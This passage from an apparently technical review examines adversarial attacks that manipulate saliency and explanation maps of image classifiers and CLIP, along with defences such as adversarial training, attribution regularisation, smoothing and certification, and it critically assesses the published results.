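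"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods, each tested on 100 random ImageNet images with a VGG-16 network. Each attack used a few thousand gradient steps to alter an image so that its explanation map would match that of another image. A picture of a dog, for example, might get the map of a cat. The new maps closely matched their targets, no predicted label changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. In the paper's opening illustration, the map of an altered photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

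These results show that small perturbations can produce almost any explanation map, but not how the damage grows with the perturbation budget. They can't be compared directly with those of Ghorbani and colleagues because the two sets of results don't share a common ε.

The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. If a small move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved. In the two-input example, the inputs with output 1.51 form two straight lines that meet at a corner, where the gradient turns by 37°.

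For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that if two points on such a surface are a distance d apart, measured along the surface, then the gradient scaled to length 1 changes by at most

|λ_max| · d ≤ βC · d

Here λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinitely large β, so it has no finite bound. A smaller β gives a smoother surface and a tighter bound, which is the basis of one defence.

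The theorem uses ℓ2 distance, which makes it weak for an ℓ∞ ball. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 12.2. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2 anyway, so over that distance the theorem gives a tighter limit only if the curvature is below about 0.16. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so a curved surface doesn't guarantee that an attacker will find a harmful perturbation.

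Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) offer a different geometric account in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked the labels of networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found that the saliency maps often changed a lot even when the attack failed to change the label. They argue that real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Training fixes how the network behaves along that surface but barely constrains its slopes at right angles to it. Those slopes can be large, and they affect both the attack and the saliency map. The theoretical part of this argument assumes unlimited data and an infinitely wide network, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for real networks.

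### Fooling the classifier and its explanation together

If an ordinary adversarial example makes a network call a dog a truck, the saliency map often looks wrong too, and a person checking it might become suspicious. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested how much protection this gives in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. Their attacker wants a wrong label t and a map that looks innocent, such as the map of the unaltered image. The attack minimises

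(cross-entropy loss for t) + λ‖I(x′) − mₜ‖²

where mₜ is the desired map and λ sets its importance. It uses PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, which is 8/255, and steps of 1/255.

The search works better if it starts with several hundred steps of an ordinary attack on the label and then adds the map. Zhang and colleagues also had to smooth the ReLUs for gradient saliency. This wasn't necessary for Grad-CAM, because the grids aₖ change with the image even where the gradients that weight them do not.

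The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Map distance is the average absolute difference from the original map, on a scale from 0 to 1. CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM, MASK searches for the smallest part of the image whose removal changes the prediction, and RTS trains a second network to produce the maps.

| Explanation | Success in forcing label t | Map distance, ordinary PGD | Map distance, joint attack |
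|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The extra goal barely weakened the attack. The joint attack also succeeded every time against Grad-CAM, with a map distance of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for ordinary PGD. On a competition-winning skin lesion classifier, it again produced wrong diagnoses with maps that looked like the originals.

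Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can choose the label and the map independently. To test this, they ran attacks that aimed for both a wrong label and a map highlighting a randomly placed patch. For CAM, the maps were 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original map, so the attacker had nearly full control. For gradient saliency, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, which is much weaker evidence that an attacker can produce any map.

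Images that fool one explanation method rarely fool another. When Zhang and colleagues attacked gradient saliency and then computed the CAM map, its distance from the original map was 0.24, slightly worse for the attacker than the 0.22 under ordinary PGD. They suggest that each method captures only one aspect of the network's behaviour, which leaves the attacker free to change the rest. Comparing maps from several methods might therefore expose an attack, but the attacker could include them all in the objective.

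Zhang and colleagues also give a reason why integrated gradients should be harder to fool. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so if an attack raises the probability of "truck" from 0.01 to 0.99, the scores for "truck" must change by at least 0.98 in total. They acknowledge that this limit may be too loose to stop an attack. A change of 0.98 would be invisible if spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph. The limit can also vanish if the viewer always sees the map for the predicted class, because the old map for "dog" and the new one for "truck" may have almost the same total.

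### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The attacks so far all need the network's gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) describe one in *EXIAA* that needs only its predictions and its saliency maps, and takes a single step. For a picture of a dog, it works as follows:

1. Find the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat".
2. From a collection of cat pictures, take one that the network labels "cat" with the highest confidence.
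3. Compute the saliency map of the cat picture and keep the top k per cent of its positive scores.
4. At those positions, replace each value of the dog picture with (1 − α) times itself plus α times the value in the cat picture.

Pesce and colleagues tested gradient saliency, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT on two ImageNet classifiers: a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. With α between 0.03 and 0.15, the attack changed the explanation maps much more than Gaussian noise did, and the transformer's maps changed more than the ResNet's.

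The blending method has no explicit ℓp budget and uses a structural similarity index to measure closeness to the original image. But the blending formula implies an ℓ∞ limit, because no pixel value can change by more than α. At α = 0.03 the perturbation just fits inside the usual 8/255 ball, while at 0.15 it could reach 38/255. The blended images were slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy images were, so a small part of blending's advantage over noise may come from a larger perturbation.

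Explanations from vision-language models such as CLIP can also be attacked. CLIP can explain why a picture matches a phrase with a map that scores each patch of the picture by how similar its features are to those of the phrase. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) present X-Shift, an attack that moves this map towards an unrelated phrase. In one example, CLIP still recognises a bench, but the map moves from the bench to the background. The attack has separate loss terms for moving the map and for keeping the prediction. Babadi and Karimipour call it grey-box, but it uses the model's gradients, so it would usually be classed as white-box.

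The evidence for X-Shift is mixed. Babadi and Karimipour compare the top patches before and after the attack, measuring overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, the overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. About 62% of the top patches stayed the same at 0.45 and about 93% at 0.87, so in some settings the map hardly changed.

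No probability changed by more than 0.004, which is part of the evidence given for stable predictions, but changes this small don't guarantee that the label stays the same. In the paper's comparison with older attacks, FGSM changed the label in one case where no probability changed by more than 0.0014. The probabilities may all be so close together because their formula leaves out the scaling factor that CLIP normally uses. In the same comparison, X-Shift did preserve the label in both of its test cases.

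That comparison gives X-Shift a budget of 4/255 and the older attacks 128/255, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so the older attacks changed the label, as expected. In a test of the separate loss terms, removing the term that is supposed to move the map lowered the overlap from 0.79 to 0.72. The map therefore moved further without the term, although Babadi and Karimipour read the same numbers as proof that it is essential.

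### Attacks that alter the model

The threat is different if the attacker controls the model. Babadi and Karimipour cite Heo and others (2019), who trained networks to produce misleading maps under Grad-CAM and similar methods, and Slack and others (2020), who did the same for LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a prediction by querying the model on many altered versions of the input. Slack's model detects those artificial queries and returns innocuous predictions for them, while its predictions on real inputs are biased in whatever way its owner wants. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why this is possible, which is that a function fixed on the surface where the real data lie can be extended to the rest of the input space with freely chosen slopes at right angles to that surface. An owner could therefore keep a model's outputs on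 real data and still choose much of what a gradient map displays. None of these attacks perturbs the user's image, so an ℓ∞ budget does not limit them.

### Which reasons for the ball carry over

Attacks on the input differ in what they limit:

| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Label the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | ℓ∞, up to 8/255 | the original |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | no budget, similarity measured afterwards | the original |
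| Zhang and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.031 | a chosen wrong one |
| Chen and colleagues | ℓ2 | the original |
| Pesce and colleagues | no budget, but ℓ∞ of at most α | the original |
| Babadi and Karimipour | only the k largest changes kept, 4/255 in one comparison | the original |

The argument from pixel precision also applies to explanations. If two image files differ only in how they round the same scene, an explanation map that highlights the truck in one and the cloud in the other is a poor guide to what the scene contains. As with labels, this argument supports a budget of about 1/255, not 8/255. The ℓ∞ ball is also convenient for attacking explanations, because sign steps and clipping work for any objective that has a gradient.

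The assumption that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball is much weaker for explanations than for labels. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a network that calls it a dog is wrong. But a saliency map that is correct at the centre of the ball may be incorrect elsewhere in it. In the two-input example, the true gradient is (2, 1) at the first point and (1, 2) at the second. A method that returned (2, 1) at both would be more stable but would misdescribe the model at the second point. Ghorbani and colleagues accept this, writing that saliency "correctly" captures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and they attribute the fragility to the network. A method that returned the same map for every image would withstand all these attacks, even though it would not explain the model's predictions.

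Whether a changed map is a failure therefore depends on what the user takes it to mean. An engineer who wants the network's slope at one exact input has no reason to object to the change. A doctor who reads the map as showing where the disease is would expect the same answer from two scans that look identical. The attacks are good evidence that it isn't safe to read gradient maps that way.

There is also no natural equivalent of robust accuracy for explanations, because a map changes by degrees and someone has to decide how much change is too much. Under any measure, the change an attack finds is still only a lower bound on the worst case. It is useful to compare that change with how much explanations differ without an attack. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and others, who compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of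 the same prediction. By that measure, an attack that lowers the rank correlation to 0.5 changes the explanation no more than switching to another method might.

Gilmer and colleagues asked who would need small perturbations to carry out an attack, and the same question applies to attacks that keep the label. An attacker able to alter a medical scan would have to prefer a correct diagnosis with a misleading map to a wrong diagnosis. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that such a map could lead a surgeon to biopsy the wrong place, which is possible but rather specialised. The joint attack has a clearer purpose, since it gets a wrong label past a person who checks the map. That person can usually see the picture as well, so the attacker has a reason to keep the perturbation hard to notice.

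## Making explanations stable under small perturbations

Adversarial training is designed only to produce correct labels, but it also makes a network's saliency maps sparser, with most of the importance on fewer pixels. The maps often look more like the object in the picture, too. Other defences target the maps directly by changing the loss, the activation functions or the learning rate.

### A gradient penalty inside adversarial training

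By the dual-norm rule, a perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball raises the linearised loss by at most ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. Putting this into the min-max objective gives

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

To first order, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget is ordinary training plus a penalty on the absolute size of every entry of the input gradient, ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty would be ε‖∇ₓL‖₂.

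The two penalties affect a map differently. Suppose fitting the data alone gives a score with slopes a = (1.0, 0.05) in two input values, and choosing other slopes g adds ½‖g − a‖₂² to the loss. With ε = 0.1, the best slopes under the ℓ1 penalty are (0.9, 0). The penalty lowers each slope by the same amount and stops at zero, so the weak input disappears from the map. Under the ℓ2 penalty, the best slopes are (0.90, 0.045), in the same proportion as the original slopes.

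The argument is only approximate for real networks. The penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, which combines the gradients of all the logits, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a single logit. A network can also shrink its loss gradient by becoming more confident, which needn't change the map's proportions.

For one-layer networks, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives sparse integrated-gradients scores. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They studied two-class problems and a method closely related to adversarial training, which penalises both how far an attacker in the perturbation ball could push the score towards the wrong class and, through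 weight decay, large weights.

Their theorem shows that as the numbers of images and hidden units grow and both penalties shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. If many classifiers have that loss, the networks approach one that minimises the average of ‖∇ₓf‖₁ plus a measure of complexity, where f is the score. In a two-input illustration, the labels in a central square are random, so every boundary through it is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary in the square. The ℓ∞ penalty produced one with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on a single input, and the ℓ2 penalty produced a roughly diagonal one.

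The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or Mądry and colleagues' objective with cross-entropy, so the case for those rests on experiments. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity with Hoyer's index,

(√n − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√n − 1)

which is 0 if all n entries of the gradient g have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. For a one-hidden-layer network that separates CIFAR-10 frogs from ships, the index rose from 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training at about 15/255. That is still not very sparse, since a list of 3,072 normally distributed random numbers would score about 0.21. In a larger ImageNet network, too, very few gradient entries were exactly zero.

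Comparing norms gives better evidence. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, the index rose with the ℓ∞ training budget. Training against ℓ2 attacks also shrank the gradients, but the index stayed about the same or fell.

### Clear maps and faithful maps

Sparsity can't be the only reason why robust networks have clearer maps, because an ℓ2 penalty makes them clearer too. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks with a penalty on ‖∇ₓL‖₂². They measured how closely a map g resembles its image x by the alignment

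|x·g| / ‖g‖₂

For a linear two-class model with no constant term, the alignment between an image x and its saliency map equals the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary, so making the model more robust makes the map look more like the image.

The median alignment of the ImageNet networks rose with their median robustness, but within a single network, Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between the two across images. A clear map therefore doesn't show that the network is robust on that image. Alignment is also a poor test of whether a map correctly shows what the network used, because a copy of the image would get the highest possible score regardless.

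Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, 2022) compared ordinary and robust versions of five ImageNet architectures, using nine explanation methods and attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They checked whether each explanation map pointed inside the box people had drawn around the object. The robust networks did significantly better with the three gradient-based methods, but not with methods like Grad-CAM or those that mask parts of the image. The robust ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 56.25%, compared with 76.15% for the ordinary one. Someone who only wants a map that locates the object could use Grad-CAM on the ordinary network.

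Highlighting the object is different from being faithful to the network. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and fails the box test. Two common tests, deletion and insertion, are meant to measure faithfulness through changes in the network's confidence. Deletion blanks out the highest-scoring pixels first, and the map does well if confidence falls quickly. Insertion adds those pixels to a blank image, and the map does well if confidence rises quickly.

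The robust networks scored better on deletion, and the ordinary ones scored better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the robust one. A less confident network has a lower curve in both tests regardless of the quality of its maps, which improves its deletion score and worsens its insertion score. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. These tests therefore can't establish that the clearer maps are more faithful.

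Clearer saliency maps aren't always more stable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.1. Its gradient maps became sparser and changed less under random noise, while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. But the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits, where higher is less stable, rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Part of this rise may be because adversarial training makes the logits change less, which raises the ratio even if the map is no less stable.

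As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues blur the network's internal features after an early layer. On CIFAR-10, this barely changed the ratio (2.54). On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it improved the ratio from 2.88 to 2.77, near the ordinary network's 2.74, but clean accuracy fell by another four points. In a study, 65 participants found the blurred network's maps more sufficient and trustworthy, though these judgments of how the maps look don't show whether they are correct.

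### Penalising changes in attribution

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, put the explanation into the training loss. They apply integrated gradients to the loss, with the original image x as the baseline. The scores IG(x, x′) then divide the increase L(x′) − L(x) among the pixels. The objective is

min_θ E [ L(x) + λ max_{‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} s(IG(x, x′)) ]

where s reduces the scores to a single size. If s is the plain sum and λ = 1, completeness turns the second term into the maximum of L(x′) − L(x). The two L(x) terms cancel, leaving ordinary adversarial training.

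This special case also shows why adversarial training controls explanations only weakly. If a perturbation adds 5 to the loss through one pixel and removes 5 through another, the changes sum to zero and training does not penalize them. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore use the ℓ1 norm for s, which adds the absolute values and gives 10. Approximating the integral with a single gradient at x then gives the penalty λε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the same as in the first-order derivation.

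The version in the table trains on the x′ that maximises L(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁. The attack on the explanations is Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack on integrated gradients. Overlap is the share of the top 100 features that are still in the top 100 after the attack, with the top 1,000 used instead for the flower photographs. The correlation is Kendall's, which compares the order of every pair of features.

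| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Top-k overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 0.18 |
| | PGD | 98.4% | 92.5% | 62.6% | 0.24 |
| | Attribution | 98.3% | 88.2% | 72.5% | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.46 |
| | PGD | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| | Attribution | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 0.67 |
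| Traffic signs, 8/255 | Ordinary | 98.6% | 21.1% | 54.2% | 0.68 |
| | PGD | 97.6% | 83.2% | 68.9% | 0.75 |
| | Attribution | 95.7% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 0.77 |
| Flowers, 8/255 | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| | PGD | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| | Attribution | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |

On the flower images, PGD training alone achieved most of the improvement. The attribution term helped most on Fashion-MNIST, where it raised overlap by 26 points. But when Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated the Fashion-MNIST test with plain gradient maps, PGD training alone did better than training with the attribution term, with 58.4% overlap against 54.9%. The large gain was therefore specific to the explanation method used in training.

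Some of the smaller gains may be partly due to chance. A simpler variant of the method reached 71.4% overlap on MNIST when training approximated the integral with 50 segments, but only 63.6% with 60 and 59.7% with 100. A finer approximation shouldn't make explanations less stable, so these differences suggest that training is erratic. The published result uses the best of ten settings. On MNIST, the attribution term was still 10 to 20 times as large as the classification loss when training stopped. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives the method requires are the cause, and report that training becomes very unstable in deeper networks.

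### Smoothing the network

Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature bound suggests a simpler defence, replacing each ReLU with a small-β softplus. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared this with several alternatives on ResNet-50 networks they trained from scratch on Imagenette. Their attacker has an ℓ2 budget and tries to change the attribution map's direction without changing the output. They scale each map to length 1, so the sensitivity is roughly the distance between the original and attacked maps, from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal.

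| Method | Accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus throughout training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The most stable explanation maps came from a network whose accuracy on ten classes was no better than chance, so a stability score means little without the accuracy. Training with the larger learning rate gave almost as high an accuracy as the gradient penalty in about a quarter of the time. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this by arguing that large steps tend to settle where the loss is flat with respect to the weights, which they link, under several assumptions, to flatness with respect to the input. The accuracy gains may not carry over to larger datasets, since almost any regularisation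 can help a network trained from scratch on so few images.

The gains also do not always extend to transformers' attention maps. Attention weights add up to 1, and larger learning rates concentrate them on fewer patches, which lets an attacker move more weight.

### Keeping the top features on top

A user who looks only at the brightest pixels doesn't need the rest of the map to stay still. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) therefore penalises a change more heavily at pixels with higher attribution. Chen, Guo and colleagues train for the ranking directly with a method called R2ET. For a top-k feature i and a lower feature j, let h be the gap between their scores. R2ET minimises

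classification loss − λ₁ · (sum of the gaps h) + λ₂ · (size of the Hessian)

The Hessian term makes the feature scores change slowly as the input changes, and the gap term widens the differences between scores, so it takes a larger change to reverse their order. Smoothing alone may not be enough, because even in a very smooth network, a small perturbation can reverse the order of two features with scores of 0.500 and 0.499.

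The table gives the share of the top 50 features that stayed in the top 50 after an ℓ2 attack on the ranking. The MNIST network compares two digits, and ADHD is a dataset of graphs. The adversarial training here uses a one-step attack on the ranking, so its poor results aren't evidence against ordinary PGD training.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
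| Softplus | 62.9% | 67.2% | 42.5% |
| Hessian penalty only | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% |
| One-step adversarial | 56.0% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| R2ET | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| R2ET, pairs near the cut-off only | 85.3% | 78.0% | 58.8% |

Softplus barely helped on CIFAR-10, although it had cut the sensitivity of the Imagenette maps by five sixths. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the argument that a map can keep its overall direction while the ranking of its top features changes. On the two image datasets, though, the Hessian penalty accounts for nearly all of R2ET's improvement, and the gap term makes a large difference only on ADHD.

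### Bounds and certificates

Chen, Guo and colleagues support R2ET with a lower bound on the gap, averaged along the line from x to a perturbed input within an ℓ2 distance ε:

average gap ≥ h − (ε/2) · ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖₂

where Hᵢ is the gradient of feature i's score at x. With a gap of 0.3, a norm of 2 and ε = 0.1, the average gap is at least 0.2. This isn't a certificate that the ranking holds, because the gap could be negative at the end of the line while its average stays positive.

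The bound can also fail for networks with kinks. In the two-input model max(2a + b, a + 2b), the gap at (0.51, 0.49) is 1 and the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1 on the average gap. But the gap at (0.49, 0.51) is −1, and the average along the line between the two points is 0.

A real certificate requires M, the largest value of ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖₂ anywhere in the ball. Features i and j then can't swap within an ℓ2 distance of h/M, which is 0.15 when h = 0.3 and M = 2. As with randomised smoothing, converting this to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so that the corners of the ℓ∞ box stay inside the ℓ2 ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and the radius is 0.0027, or 0.7/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel.

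ReLU networks allow a simpler certificate directly in the ℓ∞ norm. If interval bounds prove that every ReLU stays on or off throughout the ball, the network is exactly linear there, so the logit's gradient map can't change. But linear regions are small. Etmann and colleagues note that these regions typically end before the decision boundary, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found many of them between an image and its FGSM version. At a radius of 8/255, this test would rarely succeed on a large network.

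### How hard the attacks tried

Without a certificate, a map's measured stability depends on the attack used, as measured robust accuracy does. In Chen, Guo and colleagues' experiments on ADHD, an attack that maximised the squared distance between maps left 81.1% of the ordinary network's top features in place, while their ranking attack left 45.5%.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested the attribution-regularised networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' existing white-box attack, which was not designed for such networks. They ran the attack three times per image and kept the lowest correlation. They found that it has little effect on small images at 8/255, which makes the traffic-sign results less informative. The MNIST results warrant particular caution because PGD-trained networks on that dataset tend to learn thresholds that hide gradients from an attacker.

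Softplus gives the attacker useful second derivatives that a ReLU network lacks, so it doesn't hide gradients, and the greater danger is that the ReLU networks in a comparison look too stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues attack the ReLU networks without replacing ReLU with softplus. They explain the log-probability instead of the logit, because the softmax is curved and so has nonzero second derivatives. But those derivatives contain no information about the ReLU kinks. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by a scalar, so within a linear region the scaled map doesn't change and the attacker has no direction to follow. With ten classes, the gradient's direction can change, but only as the probabilities of the rival classes shift. The comparison on Imagenette may therefore favour the ReLU networks over the one trained with softplus.

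Hessian penalties carry a similar risk. They measure curvature at the training images, so a network could keep the penalty low by being flat at each image and bending sharply a short distance away. Attacks should therefore use random starts and include perturbations computed on a smoothed copy of the network.

### What an overlap score measures

Which network is more stable can depend on whether stability is measured by top-k overlap or rank correlation. On Fashion-MNIST, the simpler attribution method had a higher overlap than PGD training (59.2% against 46.1%) but a slightly lower correlation (0.617 against 0.625). Chen, Wu and colleagues chose Kendall's correlation because Spearman's often stayed high on maps that looked quite different. Overlap also needs a chance baseline, since two random sets of 100 pixels from an MNIST image share 13% of their pixels on average.

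Neither score accounts for where the pixels are. If every highlighted pixel on a tumour moves one place to the left, the overlap can fall sharply even though a doctor would look at the same spot. If 90% of the pixels stay on the tumour and the rest form a new patch on healthy tissue, the overlap is high, but the doctor may order a second biopsy. For a doctor, a better measure would compare regions or record whether the decision changed. Nourelahi and colleagues consider people's performance on a real task one of the most objective tests of a map, but running a study for every combination of network, training method and explanation was too expensive.
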